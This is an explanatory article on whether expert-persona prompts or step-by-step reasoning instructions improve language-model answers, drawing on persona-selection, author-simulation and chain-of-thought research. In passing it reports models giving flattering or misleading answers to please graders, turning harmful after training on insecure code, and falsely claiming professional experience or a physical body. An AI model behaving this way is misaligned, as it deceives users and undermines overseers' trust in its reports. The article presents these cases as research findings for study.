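# Careful-reasoning instructions and expert identity prompts: which improves a language model's answers, and why

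## Two ways to ask a language model for a better answer

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model, and its wording can change how often the model answers correctly. Two kinds of wording became standard advice in the early 2020s: the expert identity prompt, also called a persona or role prompt, which gives the model an identity ("You are an expert physicist"), and the deliberation instruction, which tells it how to work ("Think step by step", "Check each step before you answer"). *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) sorts 58 text-based prompting techniques into families. It lists roles under zero-shot techniques, which give the model no worked examples, and "Let's think step by step" under techniques that draw out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its final answer. It describes roles as useful for open-ended writing and perhaps,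 in some cases, for accuracy.

Here is one question under three prompts.

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | A shop raises a price by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. Is the final price higher than, lower than or equal to the original? |
| Expert identity | You are an expert accountant. A shop raises a price by 20% ... |
| Deliberation instruction | A shop raises a price by 20% ... Think step by step, and check each step before you answer. |

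The final price is lower, because 100 rises to 120 and then falls to 96. It is easy to answer "equal" because the two percentages seem to cancel out. An accountant has seen this mistake before and will probably avoid it. Someone who has never seen it can also avoid it by writing down 100, 120 and 96. So either prompt might correct a wrong answer, and we couldn't tell from the right answer alone how the model reached it.

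Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their advice on giving models a role. An older Anthropic guide listed "enhanced accuracy" among the reasons to give its Claude models one. In *Prompting best practices*, which covers the newer Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says a role focuses the model's behavior and tone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, role definitions had fallen out of fashion, but OpenAI returned them to the top of its recommended prompt structure for GPT-5.5. Whether a prompting technique carries over from one model to the next depends on why it worked, which depends on how developers trained the model.

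### From text predictor to reasoning model

A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given, which may not mean answering a question. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The model has learned the answer, but the most likely continuation may not include it. Much of prompting a base model is therefore setting up a document that a correct answer would naturally continue.

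Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and adjust the model to make each next word of those responses more probable. Verma points out that this imitation limits the model, because even a perfect copy of a demonstrator is only as good as the demonstrator. Developers often add preference tuning, which rewards the answers that people prefer, or that a second network predicts they would prefer. Verma objects that an answer can score well with this second network by being flattering, padded or misleading.

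Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name. The model writes an attempt, and the program checks the final result, such as whether the number matches or the code passes its tests. Training then makes successful attempts more probable, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Nobody grades the reasoning, and *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the objective as reinforcing any reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

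Training of this sort produced reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, even when the user doesn't ask for it. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took a base model, skipped instruction tuning, and rewarded only correct final answers and a required layout. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and training favored those that scored above the group's average. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, first-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew longer, and the model began to check its work, start over and often write the word "wait". The layout required some reasoning before the answer but gave no guidance on how to reason, and the model learned to check its work through the reward.

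This gives users much less reason to include a deliberation instruction. *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI's guide to its o-series reasoning models, calls "think step by step" unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes hurt performance.

### Authors and written reasoning

A simple probability model helps to keep the two prompts apart. It has two parts, and each comes from a separate line of work.

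Training text comes from many people who disagree with one another, though each document is mostly consistent with itself. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a good predictor of such text must infer what sort of person probably wrote the words so far. In one of his examples, a character called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 continued with the correct prediction that both fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first, then explained why Pat was wrong. The correct physics was available to the model both times, but the prompt changed whose belief it had to predict.

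The other part concerns reasoning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over all the pieces of reasoning that the model might write first, each weighted by how likely the model is to write it. They distinguish this from the probability of the same answer when the model responds at once. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) uses the same kind of sum. If one applies it separately to each kind of author and then averages over the authors, the result is:

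P(answer | question) = Σ over *a* and *z* of P(*a* | question) · P(*z* | *a*, question) · P(answer | *z*, *a*, question)

Here *a* is a kind of author and *z* is a piece of written reasoning, which may be empty. The first factor is the weight the model gives to each kind of author, the second is the chance that such an author writes that reasoning, and the third is the chance of the answer given that author and reasoning. In the price question, *a* might be an accountant or a hurried shopper, and *z* might be the line "100, 120, 96" or nothing at all.

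The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any way of sorting authors, but the claims people attach to it could be wrong. Users add an expert identity prompt to shift the weights on *a*, and a deliberation instruction to change *z* from an empty string to something useful. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) gives the reason to expect that a useful *z* exists: going straight from question to answer is sometimes hard, while the steps from question to reasoning and from reasoning to answer are each easier. For example, it is easy to multiply 100 by 1.2, and then to multiply 120 by 0.8.

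The last factor describes the model's imitation of an expert, which may be much worse than a real expert. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) attributes errors such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounting the letters in a word to the limits of the underlying network, much as a novelist who knows no chemistry will write a chemist who knows none. Choosing a different author for the model to imitate does not fix these errors.

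The other caution is that the answer may hardly depend on *z*. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests this by cutting the written reasoning short at successive points and measuring how much the model's predicted answers change. It concludes that rewarding correct answers does not by itself ensure that the answers depend on the reasoning. When they don't depend on it, a prompt that lengthens the reasoning should not improve them.

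### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a base model's training text comes from two kinds of author, ordinary ones with weight 0.8 and experts with weight 0.2. When it answers immediately, the model is right 40% of the time if it imitates an ordinary author and 80% of the time if it imitates an expert. Its overall accuracy under a plain prompt is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%.

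| Case | Weight on experts | Accuracy as ordinary author | Accuracy as expert | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 0.20 | 40% | 80% | 48% |
| Base model, expert identity | 0.70 | 40% | 80% | 68% |
| Base model, written reasoning | 0.20 | 70% | 90% | 74% |
| Tuned model, plain prompt | 0.95 | 40% | 80% | 78% |
| Tuned model, perfect expert identity | 1.00 | 40% | 80% | 80% |
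| Tuned model, written reasoning | 0.95 | 70% | 90% | 89% |

On the base model, both prompts look good enough that a researcher who tested only this model would recommend both. An identity prompt that raises the expert weight to 0.7 adds 20 points. Written reasoning that raises the two groups to 70% and 90% adds 26 points without changing the weights.

On one view of tuning, a model starts with many hypotheses about who wrote a text, and training on good responses raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted them, as in an update on evidence. Marks and colleagues discuss this view and think the strict version is too strong for the evidence, since some models appear to learn new abilities during tuning. But as a first approximation, it explains why tuning leaves an identity prompt less to add. If tuning has already put 0.95 of the weight on experts, accuracy under a plain prompt is 78%,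 and a perfect identity prompt can add only 2 percentage points. An identity prompt could also lower accuracy. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports lower scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test when the prompt named an expert, which is consistent with the formula if the extra words disrupt the third factor.

If the model doesn't already reason without being asked, written reasoning can still add 11 points, from 78% to 89%. If it does, it starts at 89%, the instruction adds little or nothing, and a perfect identity prompt adds one point. Which case applies can depend on a setting. By default, GPT-5.4 does not reason before it responds, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* advises users to encourage the model to "think" or to outline its steps. OpenAI offers no setting that turns reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra.

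The distinction matters for models trained on human judgments, because such a model can score well by reporting what a human judge would believe (the human simulator problem). Asking it to answer as a wiser judge may change only which judge it imitates. Better reasoning might make the model more accurate than the best judge it can imitate, which better imitation cannot do.

### Why the two prompts are hard to tell apart

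The table assumes that each prompt moves one thing. Real prompts probably don't behave so well, because careful authors show their working.

For the same two groups, suppose (again with invented numbers) that experts write out their working in 60% of their answers and ordinary authors in 10%. Answers with working then make up 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 of all answers, and experts wrote 0.12 of that 0.20, or three fifths. So a user who gets the model to write out steps raises the expert weight from 0.2 to 0.6 without mentioning an expert. Even if the steps themselves don't help, and accuracy stays at 80% for experts and 40% for ordinary authors, overall accuracy rises from 48% to 64%. Anyone who saw that 16-point gain would be inclined to attribute it to the reasoning.

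Conversely, an identity prompt that raises the expert weight to 0.7 also raises the share of answers with working from 20% to 45%. If working does help, some of the apparent benefit of a better author comes from the steps that such authors write down.

Some evidence suggests that a language model infers the kind of author from small cues. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful writers share surface features, such as formality, and that a model can group them by these features. They gave Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations before it began to answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against misses) of about 65%, modestly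 better than chance. Because the model had not yet produced any of the answer, Joshi and colleagues suspected that the classifier relied on the style of the question or on false assumptions built into it. If a model can infer the kind of author from style alone, "check each step carefully" may help partly because it sounds like something a careful person would write.

In practice, prompts often combine the two. The template DeepSeek-AI used to train its reasoning model describes an assistant who solves the user's question (an identity) and reasons before answering (a way of working).

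An experimenter can separate the two effects by blocking one of them. A prompt can name an expert but allow only a one-word answer, so that written reasoning cannot contribute. Another prompt can ask for an ordinary author's answer with full working. In the invented example, this second test gives 70% if the written steps themselves help and 40% if they only signal a better author, provided that the word "ordinary" keeps the assumed author the same even when the model writes like a careful one.

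## The view that answers improve when the model simulates a better author

A model trained to predict text has to predict bad writing as well as good. Some forum posts contain wrong answers, for example, and a model that always continued posts with right answers would predict those poorly. On the author-simulation view, the model estimates what sort of person is writing and continues as that person would. On this view, a capable model can give a poor answer because it estimates that the writer would give one, and an expert identity prompt can help by changing that estimate.

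### Inferring the author from the text

Andreas claims that a model predicting the next word sometimes forms a rough internal representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. Andreas also claims that this representation affects what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what they say.

His argument starts from how people write. A person's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, which produces the text. A language model gets only the text, so it has to infer the writer's beliefs, desires and intention. If a document begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", the model must predict what else someone who believes this would believe in order to continue it plausibly, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data.

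He tested both claims on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and a third believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consisted of ten propositions by a single author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. A simple classifier fitted to the network's internal state at the fifth proposition then identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, no classifier could do much better, because about one in 16 of the authors who believe everything will happen to take their first five propositions from a single set, and so look just like authors with narrower beliefs at that point.

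For the second claim, he set the network's starting state to its average for the first type of author. The network then wrote as that type 89% of the time.

The evidence from real text is messier. Andreas reviews an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network still came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favorable or unfavorable reviews to match.

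The closest thing to an expert identity prompt in his survey comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a generic prompt, models answered about 38% of the questions truthfully, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. When a second prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had deliberated carefully, the figure rose to 58%. With a third prompt, which contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, it fell below 20%. None of the prompts gave information about the questions, so the knowledge behind the extra correct answers must already have been in the model.

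That 20-point gain is good evidence that context changes which answers a model gives, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the professor, because the helpful prompt also contained examples of truthful answers and described the author's wish to be truthful. Extra written reasoning probably contributed little, though, because the prompt only described the professor as having deliberated and didn't get the model to write out any deliberation.

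### Prompts that invoke a skilled writer

The pseudonymous writer janus developed the same idea in an influential essay, *Simulators* (2022), which compares a predictive model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern how a person behaves but don't share the person's goals. The essay likewise distinguishes the model (the simulator) from the characters and processes it simulates (the simulacra). Training rewards the model for realistic text, which often means reproducing people's mistakes. The essay quotes a Reddit user who told a model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself and immediately got the correct answer. This is only an anecdote, and janus adds that such a prompt isn't guaranteed to get the best answer the model could give.

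Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested a prompt of this kind on French-to-English translation with GPT-3, a base model. One of their prompts followed the French phrase with a statement that a "masterful French translator" flawlessly translates it. They tested two sizes of the model and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human reference.

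| Prompt | Smaller model (Babbage) | Larger model (Curie) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt in the style of the original GPT-3 tests | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| The same style with ten worked examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the names of the languages, each with a colon | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Masterful translator | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The masterful translator prompt beat the plain prompt by 10.6 points on the smaller model and 14.2 on the larger. The prompt with two language names and two colons, which mentions no writer, achieved most of that gain on the smaller model and slightly exceeded it on the larger. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that under the plain prompt GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores for a student to fill in, instead of attempting a translation. With both of their better prompts, an English translation was the only natural thing to write next. The word "masterful"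 may have added three points on the smaller model, but it added nothing on the larger one.

The paper's explanation covers more than the simulated author's skill. A base model predicts how anyone might continue a prompt, rather than how one person would, and Reynolds and McDonell describe this as a superposition of authors. A good prompt rules out the authors, documents and tasks that the user doesn't want. Naming a type of person does this in few words, because a familiar type implies many habits. For example, Reynolds and McDonell suggest staging a conversation between a teacher and a student to get thorough, simple explanations that correct the user's mistakes. On this account, an identity prompt could help a base model a great deal just by making clear that someone is about to answer the question, without making the model imitate anyone cleverer.

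### Matching the quality of the context

If a model estimates the author's ability from the text, evidence of a poor author should make its work worse. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found this in Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on code. They gave it programming tasks preceded by correct example code, example code with subtle bugs, or no examples, and tested the code it wrote.

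Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after sound ones, so it was capable of better code than it wrote after the buggy ones. This gap widened as the models got larger, although *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. The paper classes the result as unwanted imitation. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, and a better predictor follows that pattern more closely.

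Chen and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to write correct code, and it helped only a little. Author simulation can explain this, because bugs in a file are more direct evidence of the programmer's skill than an instruction that anyone could put at the top. Anyone can also write "You are an expert", so a few paragraphs that only an expert could have written might improve answers more.

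The paper itself raises a simpler explanation, that unfamiliar input may just confuse the model. The growing gap is some evidence against this, since one would expect larger models to be harder to confuse.

In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) varied the simulated author directly. They used phrases such as "If you were a ..." to ask two instruction-tuned models, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), to respond as people of different ages and professions.

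In the first experiment, Vicuna played characters of different ages in a game where it chose ten times between two options with unknown average payoffs. It played 12,000 games at each of the main ages. Its winnings rose with the character's age up to 20, then did not change significantly up to 60. Up to age 20, older characters also explored less and stuck more to the option that had paid well, which matches the differences psychologists find between children and adults.

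The second experiment used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Salewski and colleagues took the model's choice from the first thing it wrote after the question, so written reasoning could not contribute and any difference had to come from the identity prompt. Vicuna scored highest as an expert in the exact subject, lower as an expert in a related subject, and lower still in an unrelated one. A prompt that mentions a "high school computer science expert" also reveals what the question is about, which might help by itself, so they repeated the test with a standard prompt that named the subject for every character. Accuracy went up and the ranking stayed the same, so the identity seems to have had some effect beyond the hint.

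The accuracy of ChatGPT, the stronger model, followed the same order across the three kinds of expert. However, it did about as well answering as a "person" or an "average student" as it did answering as an expert in a related field. So for ChatGPT, only an exactly matched expert could raise accuracy, and a poorly matched one lowered it.

The largest differences came from descriptions. The models described types of car in about 45 words, and an image classifier had to recognize the cars from the descriptions alone. With ChatGPT's descriptions, the classifier was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT played a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time when it played a 20-year-old. Some of this gap is just the model following the prompt, because a user who asks for a toddler's description presumably wants a vague one. ChatGPT's descriptions were also about twice as useful when it played a car mechanic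 describing cars or an ornithologist describing birds as when the professions were swapped.

The persona's sex also made a difference. ChatGPT described cars better when prompted to be a man, and Vicuna described birds better when prompted to be a woman. Playing a man or a woman doesn't make a model reason better about cars or birds, so these differences probably come from stereotypes in the training text. They are some of the clearest evidence in the study that the models were imitating a kind of person.

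### The assistant as a selected character

Vicuna and ChatGPT had already been instruction-tuned, so they had a default character before a prompt named another. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is a theory of where that default comes from. In this theory, a base model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, including real people, fictional people and robots from films. Post-training, the later stage of training, then selects and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. A chatbot's user is mostly dealing with this character, and its traits explain most of what the chatbot does.

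If the theory is right, training a model to give a certain response should make the Assistant generally more like the sort of character who would give it. Marks and colleagues cite several odd results that fit this prediction. For example, models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also expressed a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because a decent programmer might also write it on request.

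Another of their examples shows that changing a model's character can change its factual answers. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. It even said that the United States has 38 states, though this training included nothing about the number of states.

The behavioral evidence consists of responses that developers are unlikely to have trained for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine, promised a customer that it would make a delivery in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Such slips make sense if the Assistant is a character built largely from human characters.

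An Anthropic study looked for these characters inside the networks. It prompted each of three openly available models to play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the Assistant, with evaluators, consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. Base versions of some of the models had a very similar dimension, associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. A tuned model's default character therefore seems to start out close to a competent professional, although the dimension measures resemblance to the Assistant, not accuracy.

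A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the theory objected that much of the evidence could have supported it whichever way the results came out. Most people who write insecure code are careless but well-meaning, so if the models had stayed harmless after training on it, the critic argued, that would also have looked like a success for the theory. Marks and colleagues reply that this code didn't resemble ordinary carelessness, because the model filled in a few missing lines and put a vulnerability in them every time. They also point to the bird names, a result the critic conceded is harder to explain both ways. The critic's main request, for surprising predictions made in advance, still seems right.

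Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. At one extreme, all of a chatbot's goals belong to the Assistant and the network only runs the simulation. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant when that is useful. They don't think current evidence settles the matter, and some of it fits neither a pure predictor nor a pure character. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message that said a coin flip would decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. It predicted the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model showed no such preference, so tuning had changed how the model predicts text even when the Assistant isn't speaking.

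Interpretability researchers may also overestimate how much of the Assistant is human, because they may find it easier to recognize internal features that come from human text than features that later training created.

The larger doubt is that reinforcement learning, which developers now use much more, can reward abilities that no character in the training text ever had. Marks and colleagues saw no sign during 2025 that their theory was becoming a worse guide to behavior, but they think it could become much less useful. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is already an incomplete account of how AI behaves.

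### What an expert identity should add to a tuned assistant

None of this evidence measures whether "you are an expert" makes a modern assistant more accurate, but the theory implies that the phrase should add very little, as with the tuned model in the invented example. Post-training rewards accurate and thoughtful responses, so the character it selects is already knowledgeable and careful.

By contrast, a prompt that says a small child or a crank is answering gives the model new information that points away from its default character. Accuracy could then fall a long way, so identity prompts should be able to lower a good assistant's accuracy much more than they can raise it. ChatGPT's results in 2023 lean this way, since a neutral character already matched an expert in a related field, while an expert in an unrelated field did worse. The effect should also depend on how readily a model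 takes on a role. When the researchers in Anthropic's study pushed a model's internal activity toward the Assistant end, it became harder to persuade the model to play someone else.

Under this theory, a prompt that names an expert in exactly the right field might still help a little. The roles nearest to the Assistant in that study included "generalist", and a generalist may answer a question about tax law less well than the model could. The theory would not easily explain a strong assistant gaining many points, across all sorts of subjects, from the word "expert" alone. Accuracy studies on tuned assistants can test for such a gain.

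### Missing knowledge

Telling a model that it is a cardiologist doesn't teach it any cardiology. This is the main limit on identity prompts, and proponents of the author-simulation view mostly accept it. According to *Simulators*, a model can simulate characters of any skill level up to the limit of its own ability. Andreas notes that even with Professor Smith in the prompt, 42% of the answers on TruthfulQA were wrong, which he attributes partly to gaps in the models' knowledge. In the study by Salewski and colleagues, Vicuna scored near chance in subjects such as formal logic and college chemistry, and the ranking of experts no longer held there because the model had no better answer to give as the right expert.

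Marks and colleagues point out that a novelist may know the facts and still want a character to get them wrong. In that case, making the character better informed would fix the error. A language model's wrong answer could likewise come from imitating someone who is mistaken, or it could come from a gap in the model's own knowledge, and the user can't tell which from the answer alone.

Trying other ways of getting the answer can sometimes show whether a model lacks an ability or just isn't using it. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if another prompt, or a small amount of further training, gets it to do the task. If a model fails a question under a plain prompt but reliably answers it under another that contains no hint, it already had what it needed. If it fails under every prompt and after light training, an expert identity is unlikely to help and may do harm by making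 the answer sound more authoritative. In Anthropic's study, some models falsely claimed years of professional experience when researchers pushed them away from the Assistant persona.

janus resists one version of the objection, which is that a simulated expert can never be better than the best expert in the training text. A model that learns from everyone's writing might combine knowledge that no single writer had. The essay's example is the Decision Transformer, a system that learned from recordings of random behavior and still matched the best methods of its kind. So the ceiling is what the model has learned, which could be higher than any author it learned from.

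It's less clear that a prompt can reach that ceiling by describing a better author, because the model still has to predict what such an author would write. Reynolds and McDonell tried a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question, living or dead, real or fictional. They asked it what humankind should do to ensure that advanced AI is aligned. GPT-3 chose Elon Musk as the expert, and had the narrator express surprise at not getting a philosopher or a computer scientist. Musk is a believable choice within the story, but picking an expert this way is a poor method of finding the best available answer.

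For hard questions, janus recommends prompting the model to simulate a process of finding the truth, rather than using a more impressive name. The prompt should leave room for several steps, because once the text contains a premature answer, the rest tends to be a rationalization of it.

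## The view that answers improve because written reasoning adds computation

Added computation is another reason to follow janus's advice, separate from any reason involving authors. A language model does a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, but it can do more by writing down intermediate results and using them. On this view, "think step by step" helps because the written steps let the model calculate something that it couldn't reliably calculate before a one-word answer. The instruction should then help most on problems with many interdependent steps, and a careful tone should add nothing unless the written steps are useful.

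### How a written step adds work

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). A transformer has a fixed number of layers. At each position, each layer gathers information from that position and earlier ones (a step called attention), then transforms the result. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and runs through all its layers again to get the next.

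A transformer layer processes many positions in parallel, but it can only use results from the layers below it. In a model with 80 layers, a calculation can pass through at most 80 layers before the model produces a token, however hard the question is. That token then enters at the bottom layer, so the next calculation can build on it using all 80 layers. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

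For example, suppose boxes 1, 2 and 3 hold a red, a green and a blue ball, respectively. Someone makes four swaps, each between the contents of two boxes. Which ball ends up in box 1?

| Step | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red | green | blue |
| Swap 1 and 2 | green | red | blue |
| Swap 2 and 3 | green | blue | red |
| Swap 1 and 3 | red | blue | green |
| Swap 1 and 2 | blue | red | green |

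The answer is blue. Each row depends only on the row above it and the next swap, so a model that writes out the rows only has to apply one swap at a time, however long the list is.

A model that answers immediately has to combine all the swaps within its layers. It could save time by merging the first swap with the second while merging the third with the fourth, then merging the two results. Eight swaps would take three rounds, and a thousand would take ten. But longer lists still take more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

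Even three objects were hard for the models of 2022. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave puzzles of this kind to an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The model got 31.3% right when it answered directly, about the rate expected from guessing, and 52.4% right when it wrote out steps first.

### What the theorems prove

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) relates what a transformer could compute to how many tokens it may write before its answer. The results are theoretical and assume the best possible settings of the model's internal numbers. In the table, *n* is the length of the question.

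| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer could then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what a circuit of fixed depth can compute (a class called TC⁰) |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | At least everything a finite-state machine can compute, such as the result of a list of swaps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

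Swap tracking shows the difference between the first row and the third. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that the hardness result needs five or more objects, so the three-box example illustrates the mechanism but isn't a hard case in the theory. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer tracking five objects can't handle swap lists of every length without writing intermediate tokens. Writing about one token per swap is enough to handle them.

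The positive results come from explicit constructions. Li and colleagues show that *T* written tokens are enough to imitate any logic circuit with *T* gates. Each token records one gate's output. To produce the next token, the model uses attention to look up the two earlier values that the next gate needs, then computes that gate's output. Merrill and Sabharwal give a similar construction for a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with one token for each step of the machine.

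Li and colleagues explain why a short chain of thought gives no new power in principle on very long problems. If each token is a 0 or a 1, *T* tokens can form only 2 to the power *T* different texts. When *T* is the base-2 logarithm of the problem's length *n*, that is just *n* texts, and a circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the consistent one.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on several such problems, including combining a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy on that task mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Only the transformers that wrote out the running result solved it well.

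To check whether these transformers did better just because the written steps gave them more to learn from, the researchers trained others to predict the same running results, but didn't let them use those results as input for later steps. These other transformers did worse on all three of the problems that theorists think can't be done in parallel. The experiment is also evidence against author simulation as a complete explanation, because the written steps helped even though the training data consisted of generated sequences, with no careful or careless writers to imitate.

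Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their positive results don't imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) trained transformers on similar tasks and found that the models seemed to learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length instead of one rule they could apply repeatedly.

The theorems also concern problems of unlimited length, so they are of little use for understanding a four-step word problem, which a large model might well solve within its layers. To find out why chain of thought raised scores on ordinary questions, researchers had to change the written reasoning and see which changes removed the gain.

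### Reasoning before and after the answer

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put worked examples in the prompt, usually eight. The standard version gave a question and an answer for each example, and the chain-of-thought version added the reasoning between them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, adding the reasoning raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%.

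The gain from written reasoning depended heavily on the number of steps in the problem. PaLM scored 94.1% with or without written reasoning on problems that needed a single operation. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, written reasoning raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Wei and colleagues then tried three variations to find out what the reasoning contributed:

- **Equation only.** The model wrote an equation before its answer, with no explanation in words.
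- **Dots.** The model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, which gave it extra tokens but no written content.
- **Reasoning after the answer.** The examples contained the usual reasoning, but the answer came first.

The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. MAWPS is a collection of mostly easier word problems. In the letters task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Lady Gaga" becomes "ya". In the coin task, it says whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't.

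| Prompt | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 50.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Dots | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

Equations alone achieved about half of the gain on MAWPS and none of it on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think the GSM8K questions were too complicated for the model to turn directly into an equation. In one, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first half of a session and 25% more in the second. With equations only, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. The answer should be 9, and LaMDA also got the sum wrong. With words, it worked out that the player scored 5 points in the second half, then added 4 and 5.

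The last variation, which puts the explanation after the answer, is the best test here of author simulation. Its examples still show someone who explains their answers carefully, so most of the gain should remain if it came from imitating such a person. But a model writes from left to right, so the explanation can't affect the answer. Accuracy fell to about the level of the standard prompt in arithmetic and coin flips, and to zero in the letters task.

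The test isn't perfect, because people who give the answer first and explain it later may be less careful than people who work towards it. The standard prompt also had correct answers in its examples, so it may already have suggested a competent author. This would explain why a careful style added nothing, but not the extra 72 points in the letters task.

Who wrote the reasoning mattered less than where it was placed. Wei and colleagues had two other people write the steps in their own styles, and also used solutions from crowd workers with no background in machine learning. With these examples, LaMDA scored between 12.6% and 17.6% on GSM8K, close to or above the original 14.3%. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%. The writer mattered more on coin flips, where scores ranged from 71.4% to 99.6%, but even the lowest was far above the standard prompt's score.

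Chain of thought made most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters worse. They wrote fluent steps that didn't make sense. This can be consistent with the computation view, because each extra step is also another chance to make a mistake. If a solution has ten steps and one error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish correctly about 90% of the time. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish correctly only about 11% of the time, so guessing might work better.

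### "Let's think step by step" and its rivals

Worked examples show the model how to solve a type of problem, so they could explain some of the gain in the study by Wei and colleagues. Kojima and colleagues removed the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, let it write its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to ask for the final answer. With the instruction-tuned GPT-3, accuracy on MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. The largest PaLM model also improved on MultiArith, from 25.5% to 66.1%.

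They then compared 16 wordings on MultiArith, including these:

| Text at the start of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
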